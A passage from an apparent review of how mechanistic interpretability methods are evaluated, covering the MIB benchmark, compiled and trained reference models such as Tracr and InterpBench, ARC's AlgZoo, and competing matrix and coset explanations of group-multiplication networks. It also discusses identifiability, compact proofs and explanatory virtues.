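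Even with a shared benchmark, copying a score from one paper to another can mislead. EAP-IG's CPR for IOI in Gemma-2 is 3.20 in Arad and colleagues' table, which they label as private-test results, but 5.62 in Nikankin and colleagues' public-test results. The improved edge selection scores 3.01 and 5.45, slightly below the EAP-IG baseline in both tables. But someone who compared the new method's 5.45 with the baseline's 3.20 would wrongly report a large improvement.

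In the causal variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. In Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. It did not help with the carry, where IIA went from 54% to 53%. The more flexible version did about as well overall.

### The leaderboard in 2026

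The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and in September 2026 the top circuit method was the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking by patching the components outside a circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that it scores 5.6 on average across models and tasks. This must be a CPR score, since lower is better for CMD. EAP-IG averages about 1.6 over the 11 pairs in the shared task's table.

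A CPR of 5.6 requires circuits that far overshoot the model. If the full model's logit difference is 3 on the original input and −3 on the counterfactual, a circuit with f = 5.6 has a logit difference of about 31, roughly ten times the model's. Such a circuit may contain parts that support the right answer, but it doesn't behave like the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits, and circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB's public data. CMD averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution (calculated from sums of 1 − CMD of 9.1 and 1.0). Matryoshka Attribution's average was worse than that of the random rankings in the shared task's results. The researchers found that its higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. But its curve also rose earlier on average, so it did better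 on their logarithmic score too.

JuntaLearner isn't the best method by CMD either. EAP-IG's average CMD is less than 0.1 in the shared task's table, but it uses edge circuits, which tend to score better than the node circuits in this comparison. Which method currently leads therefore depends on both the score and the unit.

The benchmark is still useful for smaller comparisons. Arora and colleagues tested RelP by substituting it for the gradient calculation in MIB's two best attribution methods and running them on Llama 3.1. Because the tasks, counterfactuals and scoring were fixed, they could attribute a difference in CMD to that change. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) has since announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability, with its own challenge.

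### Objections to the benchmark

DAS has an advantage over SAEs in the causal variable track because it is trained on the same variable it is then tested on. Mueller and colleagues deliberately included both supervised and unsupervised methods, and they score them on held-out examples. This prevents DAS from winning by memorising examples, but it doesn't remove the advantage. The comparison between SAE latents and plain vector entries is fairer and more damaging to SAEs.

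Supervision becomes a bigger problem as featurizers become more flexible. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can find a variable in a network with random weights. Arad and colleagues cite this result and call for more controls to confirm that the non-linear entries isolate concepts in the model rather than ones the featurizer has learned itself. An untrained copy of Llama-3.1 would be one such control. Until someone runs it, the rise from 75% to 84% is weak evidence of a better account of the model.

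A second objection is that the causal model may be wrong. MIB includes a carry variable on the assumption that a model adds the way children learn to at school. Llama-3.1-8B, which stores sums on several circles according to Feucht and colleagues, might not represent the carry as a separate variable. RAVEL has a similar weakness. If a model works out the continent from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also move it to Asia, but MIB would count that as a failure to isolate the country. The 75% accuracy rule ensures that the model can do the task, but not that it does it in the assumed way. The benchmark can still rank methods because it tests them all under the same assumption, but a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the variable doesn't exist in the model. For circuits, MIB also includes an InterpBench model whose circuit is known, but it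 has no equivalent for causal variables.

The circuit scores may also favour methods that search with the same ablation that the benchmark uses for scoring. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues conclude that counterfactual patching works better. But MIB scores every circuit with counterfactual patching, so the result could reflect the match between search and test. The InterpBench model gives a partial check because scores on it depend on whether a method ranks the correct edges highest. On that test, EAP scored 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with counterfactuals. This is only one small model, but it suggests that the large gap in CMD overstates the difference between the two ablations.

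Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found, on their own tasks, that each method came out ahead more often on the test that resembled its training. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching what lies outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and it scored higher on faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default version in eight of 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, and removing its circuit hurt task performance more than removing Matryoshka Attribution's in 12 of the 15.

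A benchmark also steers research towards whatever its designers chose to measure. MIB addresses this by reporting two circuit scores, CPR and CMD, for two different goals, but neither measures damage to other tasks. For four of five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the target task about as much as the strongest methods did. For three of the five, however, it did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the target. Those heads seem to be general-purpose rather than a circuit for one task. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that the shared task didn't compare running times, which determine whether a method is practical for a large model.

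The broadest complaint is that finding a circuit doesn't explain how it works. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB's circuit track and similar datasets test only whether a method finds the right components. A method could get a perfect CMD on IOI without anyone knowing that some of the circuit's heads detect repeated names and others copy the remaining name. The paper proposes a separate benchmark, built on InterpBench, in which AI agents have to explain what each component does and how the components work together.

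## Can methods be tested on models whose mechanism is already known?

A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small has no known mechanism to check it against. Some researchers therefore build networks that carry out an algorithm they have chosen. This algorithm serves as a reference mechanism, and they can compare a method's results with it.

### Scores that need an answer key

A faithfulness score only compares outputs, so a circuit with the wrong parts can score well. Geng and colleagues even found circuits in reference models that scored higher than the true one while reproducing the model's behaviour less well. Researchers who know the true edges can check the circuit itself:

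precision = true edges returned / all edges returned

recall = true edges returned / all true edges

Suppose the true circuit has four edges, and a method returns five edges, three of which are true. Its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. Returning the whole network would give perfect recall but poor precision.

Most methods rank edges instead of returning a fixed set, so both scores depend on the cutoff. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit. If a method ranks six edges in the order true, false, true, false, false, false, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one true and one false edge. The true edge ranks higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875.

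A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. CMD has no such fixed scale because, as Mueller and colleagues note, its best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate for a realistic network. But a ranking with a high AUROC can contain many errors if the circuit is small. With 10 true edges among 1,000, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, about 50 false edges rank above each true one.

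### Tracr: compiling a program into weights

The compiler described in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) takes programs written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation picks out some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

Their main example computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions. For "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

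1. Turn the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
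6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. One MLP layer and one attention head perform all the computation, and the other two layers do nothing.

Step 5 rules out superposition, which may be one of the main difficulties in real models. Lindner and colleagues tried to add it by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The "x" model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. At eight dimensions, it had dropped the unnecessary tokens and stored the position codes in overlapping directions.

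Compression can also change the mechanism. One compressed model sorted numbers with almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. The original stores each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the model's mechanism exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

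### InterpBench: training a network to follow a causal model

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, which is very unlike an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead used gradient descent to train networks that follow a given causal model. They matched each variable in the causal model with a part of a new transformer, such as an attention head or an MLP, and left some heads unmatched. The training loss has three terms:

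- **Behaviour.** The network should give the right answer when nobody intervenes.
- **Interchange.** When a matched part takes its value from another input, the network's output should equal the causal model's output after the same swap.
- **Strictness.** When an unmatched part takes its value from another input, the output should stay correct.

The first two terms come from an earlier method. When the researchers trained networks without the strictness term, swapping unmatched parts often changed the answer, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism. They trained their 16 main models with the strictness term until every swap in the validation data gave the required output.

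The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. In an example the researchers plot, the model's weight distribution is much closer to an ordinary network's than Tracr's is. When they ablated parts chosen by the search method ACDC, the changes in accuracy tracked those in ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's did.

Even when a model's mechanism is known, which parts count as the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some parts outside it did too. The strictness term allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant that later layers rely on, and zero ablation removes that constant. The researchers concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers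 consider zero ablation unreliable.

### How discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. ACDC, which intervenes on edges one at a time, had a significantly higher AUROC than every other method except EAP-IG. In an earlier comparison that mostly used circuits found by hand, ACDC had looked about as good as a method that learns which nodes to keep. Testing against InterpBench's known mechanisms helped to separate the two, and ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

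Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because it relies on gradients, which were very small in these models. The gradients may have been small because the researchers trained the models until every swap worked, so an ordinary model might not have this problem.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar IOI model for MIB. The table compares the AUROC scores on that model with the CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, where lower is better:

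| Method | AUROC, reference model | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The information flow routes method looks for similar vectors at the two ends of an edge and makes no interventions. It ties with EAP-IG (inputs) on the reference model but does far worse on GPT-2. Exact edge patching has the best CMD and the worst AUROC, but the two scores were measured on different models, so this doesn't prove that they would rank methods differently on the same model.

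Small differences in the AUROC column mean little, because the scores come from a single model and three random rankings averaged 0.44 when the expected value is 0.5. The column does show that most of the methods find real information about the circuit, but it is weak evidence that a method scoring 0.81 is better than one scoring 0.74.

The 0.28 for exact patching is harder to explain. A score that far below 0.5 means true edges tend to rank below false ones, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and the method ignores interactions because it tests each edge alone. But too few examples should mostly add noise, which would push the score towards 0.5. EAP also scores each edge separately, and it reached 0.73 even though it only estimates the effects that exact patching measures.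 Until someone finds the cause, the result is not a good reason to prefer estimates to exact measurements, especially given ACDC's success on the other 16 models.

### How far success and failure carry over

A method that succeeds on models with known mechanisms may still fail on a language model. Each InterpBench model performs one task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on these models because the models have too few features to show superposition.

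The training also discourages redundancy. The interchange term would penalize a network with backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, because the network's answer must change whenever the causal model's does. The IOI reference circuit is a simplified version of the original, so a method could recover it perfectly without being able to detect backup heads.

Failure on InterpBench is more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such a small, simple model won't give faithful results in a large one. This is usually reasonable, but EAP may be an exception. If tiny gradients caused its low scores, the models were unusually hard for gradient methods for reasons unrelated to the complexity of the mechanism. A researcher whose method fails on InterpBench should therefore check for such artefacts before abandoning the method.

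Gupta and colleagues propose making the models more realistic by training several circuits into each one and by matching variables with subspaces instead of whole heads. Matching variables with subspaces would also make it possible to test DAS and SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 2026 synthetic benchmark has some of the missing realism, including superposition and correlated features, but it provides only activations, with no network that computes anything from them.

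### AlgZoo: small models with no answer key

The opposite test starts with small trained networks that nobody has explained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) collects such networks, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for the ambitious aim of understanding a model completely. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* similarly offer a new small model to reverse-engineer most months.

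In the task ARC has studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers and gives the position of the second largest. For 0.4, 1.7, 0.9, the answer is the third position. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads one number at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons. For two numbers, ARC built a perfect version by hand with two neurons. If *a* and *b* are the neurons' current values and *x* is the next number, the update is:

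new a = ReLU(x − a + b)

new b = ReLU(−x + a − b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Both neurons start at zero. After the last number, the score is a − b for the first position and b − a for the second. With the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

### What ARC counts as full understanding

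ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss or accuracy. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate is derived from the weights and does not assume that the model will behave on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

The practical test is whether an explanation estimates the model's accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of compute. For a model with 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

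The stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in the explanation were and how surprising the model's accuracy remains given that explanation. A check that would succeed half the time by chance adds one bit. Full understanding requires a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. This limit rules out explanations that just list every weight or every possible case.

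ARC's smallest example is a trained two-number model with 10 parameters. The difference between its two scores is linear within each of six input regions. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, and comparing two coefficients in four of the regions takes four more. In the other two regions, the coefficients must be equal to within about one part in 2,048, which takes about 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation in training. The analysis predicts an error rate of 1 / (2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

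### From 32 parameters to 432

The next model takes three numbers as input and has four neurons, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Its estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the model.

ARC has not managed this for a 16-neuron, 432-parameter model that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking each region is impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The researchers instead looked for features, meaning quantities that neurons compute. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others use the maximum with one particular number left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second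 largest.

They explained five neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC used the same idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that reaches 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to it. Most importantly, the partial explanation doesn't yield a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reader of the post fitted a simple formula to the activity of four neurons with an R² of 0.992, but called it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another reader there described how the hidden state encodes positions along a spiral. That reader was asked for an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed, a request that much of the circuit research on language models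 would not meet.

ARC argues that understanding these models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. The failure is strong evidence that current methods don't give full understanding in ARC's sense, even for a tiny trained network. It is weaker evidence about partial explanations of larger models. A small network has to fit its computation into a few neurons, so it may be harder to understand *per parameter* than a large one. A language model may also solve the task in a different way.

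### Estimates for much larger random networks

Size alone does not make a network too hard to analyze. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have about 328,000 weights. To estimate the average output, they calculated approximate statistics of the activations, such as means and covariances, one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network. At some computing budgets, the squared error of their estimate was less than a hundredth of that from sampling.

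These networks had random weights, so there was no learned algorithm to find. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

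## When two explanations pass the same tests, how can one choose?

Ordinary trained networks have no reference mechanism to check an explanation against, so researchers can find two explanations that both pass their tests. This happened with small networks trained to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Each network receives two permutations of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call this set of permutations a group, and they call combining two of them group multiplication.

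### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Every permutation can have its own matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. By this account, the network works in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combination, *ab*.
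3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is the trace.

If *c* is the right answer, undoing it puts every item back where it started. The result is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The researchers studied one network in detail. Traces from just two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120 outputs. The researchers could also recover the matrix for *ab* almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Ablating the part of the activations that carried the more important kind of matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from random guessing.

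Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort permutations into cosets, which are sets of equal size such as "all permutations that move item 1 to place 5". For example, a neuron might add two numbers, one for the place where the first permutation moves item 1 and one for the place that the second permutation moves to place 5. The first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place, and the second uses the same values with opposite signs. The two cancel only if the places match, so a sum of zero means that item 1 ends up in place 5. There are 25 such combinations of item and place, and together they identify any permutation.

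They trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. For most neurons, sorting the permutations into cosets accounted for nearly all the variation in the neuron's input. In 126 of the 128 five-item networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the account predicts.

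### Why both accounts looked right

The two accounts overlap mathematically. A permutation of five items can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row *j* and column *i* if it moves item *i* to place *j*, and zeros elsewhere. The matrix's 25 entries are the answers to the 25 coset questions. A network that computes these answers therefore contains a matrix for *ab* even if it never multiplies matrices.

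The final scores match too. For this kind of matrix, the trace in step 3 is the number of items that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that *ab* and *c* share. The main matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' network are a four-dimensional version, whose trace is lower by one. Ablation couldn't distinguish the accounts either, because both relied on largely the same neurons.

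Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier evidence also fitted the coset explanation. They found no sign that the networks look up or multiply matrices, except in a simple case where the "matrix" is just 1 or −1, depending on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. The neurons' weights come from small sets of vectors that the matrices only reorder. In the main case, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them the way its permutation rearranges the items. They proved that a neuron's input weights come from such a set exactly when they show both patterns.

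Each earlier team had therefore found a real property of the neurons, but neither had fully explained the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons would carry out the multiplication. The coset account was consistent with many possible weights, including some that would make the network fail. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that peer review alone does not show which of two conflicting explanations to trust.

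### How many explanations can fit

The general question is one of identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An algorithm could do this in several ways, including:

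(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

They first looked for circuits that answered every input correctly when run alone, then for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. They then did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

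Explanations therefore failed to be unique in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the behaviour.
- One circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network.
- One algorithm matched several places in the network.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

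These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. The researchers found the same problem in a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has done such a search in a language model. However, the team did not use unrestricted alignment maps, which would have let even more algorithms pass.

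Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that having one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many places that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict the review's sentiment better than chance.

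The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation *e* is a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be after a particular swap. Its error is:

L(e) = average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − L. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error.

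The paper gives two reasons why explanations tie. In underspecification, the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation, and the remedy is to allow fewer, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. In overdetermination, the network has several routes, each enough to produce the behaviour, as with the Name Mover Heads and their backups in GPT-2 small. The remedy is to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions. A new question can rule out some of the explanations that perfectly fit the answers so far, but it can never add to them.

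Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a neuron in an XOR network represents "A or B" or "A and not B". They run the network on A = 1, B = 0, but give the neuron the value it has when A = 0, B = 1. If the neuron represents "A or B", its value is the same for both inputs, so the output stays at 1. If it represents "A and not B", it switches off and the output becomes 0. This swap settles the disagreement, but more swaps won't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that each perfectly matched the same network.

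The paper also turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. If there were no real difference, the chance of a trained network scoring higher than all 20 randomised copies would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This test catches dead-salmon results, but the paper calls it a low bar. It probably wouldn't have settled the group dispute, because both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern develop during training.

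### Compact proofs

A stricter test is to turn an explanation into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly, as Jason Gross and colleagues did in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes far too long for most networks. A good explanation should make a proof possible with much less computation.

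Wu and colleagues applied the idea to the group networks in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network.
2. For each input, calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of every wrong answer's in the copy.
3. Calculate the most that this lead could shrink in the real network.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the copy and the real network could reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the proof can't guarantee a right answer there. Explanations get two scores, one for how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and one for how quickly a computer can check the proof.

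The vector-set explanation saves time because it implies that the lead in the copy is the same for every input, so one run is enough to find it. Across 100 networks trained on the five-item task, checking the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others, with an average of 50.4%. Under the coset explanation, the guarantee was 0% for every network.

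Many of the networks with no guarantee did not follow the vector-set explanation exactly. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, for example. All 100 networks showed both the matrix and coset patterns, so the researchers might have believed they understood every network if they had looked only for those patterns.

A tight guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor guarantee, even one of 0%, is only weak evidence against it. The proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, and the guarantee also depends on how researchers translate an informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that a less pessimistic translation might have given the coset account a better result.

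The method has so far worked only on very small models. Gross and colleagues applied it to one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors add up until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center attempts something similar in its work on small networks.

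### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed how to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply their work to interpretability. They define explanatory virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and consider three to be the most important for choosing between explanations:

- **Simplicity.** This can mean the number of things the explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
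- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation predicts data that researchers did not have when they came up with it.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the explanation would improve it.

They express the last as a formula:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers this score. Suppose a researcher adds an exception to cover some awkward results. If the exception takes 10 bits to write down and improves the fit by 4 bits, the score falls by 6 bits, so the researcher should leave it out. The same criterion would count against an SAE whose designer keeps adding latents without a clear reason.

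Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, which means explaining many observations with the same few ideas. Wu and colleagues' account unifies well because a single structure explains two patterns that had seemed to compete. Circuit studies usually unify poorly because most explain one behaviour at a time and offer no general law about which circuits a network will contain.

They consider compact proofs especially promising among the four methods they assess, because a proof has to be both accurate and short. The ratings depend on their judgement, and Jaburi also worked on the group-network proofs. The researchers acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Different measures can favour different explanations, as sparsity and description length do for SAEs.

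Even an agreed measure of simplicity might not favor one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other. Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can narrow the choice, but it still depends largely on the evidence.

### Prediction on new inputs

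To compare two explanations by fruitfulness, one can look for an input on which they predict different answers and run the network on it. This can work for language models, because there are always untested prompts. It couldn't have settled the group dispute, because both algorithms give the right answer to all 14,400 questions. Settling that dispute required predictions about interventions or other networks.

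Stander and colleagues used their coset account to predict that replacing the ReLU function with the absolute value would help the network. In their account, any nonzero sum means that the answer lies outside a coset, but ReLU discards negative sums. When they made the change, the loss fell and accuracy remained perfect, which they say the matrix account does not predict. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the team's interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't explain, the results went in the same direction, so the successful predictions were only weak evidence for cosets.

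The vector-set account also explains why the networks learn some matrices more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks and found that one kind of four-dimensional matrix was much more common than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the common kind needs a set of at least five vectors, while the rarer kind needs at least ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common kind needs at least 5² = 25 neurons and the rarer kind at least 10² = 100. This supports their account, though less strongly than a prediction made before anyone knew the frequencies would have.

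*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should design interventions to separate rival explanations. Rival accounts of what a component does may predict the same damage from ablation, so researchers should say in advance which later quantities will change, how, and which will stay the same.

Neuroscience provides an example of how to choose between two such explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the pattern alone, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the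 pattern and help restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from. Backup heads in language models should be tested the same way, by ablating each group separately and then together.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Two explanations might also pass the same tests because they are the same explanation in different words. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to decide this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

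The matrix and coset accounts are not equivalent by this definition if each describes only its own pattern. Wu and colleagues showed that weights can have either pattern without the other, although the networks they trained had both.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing two models as follows:

1. Make two variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not affect how it does the task.
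2. Check whether the first model's variants have more similar activations to each other than to the second model's.
3. Do the same for the second model's variants.
4. Repeat this *n* times and count the total number of "yes" answers, *s*.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. If variants of the same model are always more similar to each other, *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0. If the comparison is no better than chance, *s* is about *n* and the score is close to 1. The method doesn't require knowing what either interpretation is.

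They tested the congruity score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

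For the IOI task, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also needs a circuit for each model, so an error in a circuit could affect the score.

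Sun and Toneva prove that, under certain assumptions, similar activations limit how different two interpretations can be. The limit is loose if an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it. Congruity can show that two models probably work in the same way, which would let researchers study the smaller one, but it can't show which of two explanations of that model is correct.

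### Can several explanations be true at once?

Some explanations that seem to compete describe a network at different levels, such as the MLP and the neurons that do Llama's date arithmetic. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that later evidence can revise. They cite studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. In such cases the higher-level explanation is more general, but researchers still need the lower-level one to predict what ablating a particular head will do.

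Not every conflict between explanations comes from a difference of level. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the kind of explanation fixed and still found incompatible accounts. In the group networks, the neurons follow cosets and their weights are combinations of matrix entries, and these claims are both true. But the claim that the hidden layer works by multiplying matrices conflicts with the claim that it does not, because both describe the same step in the same neurons.

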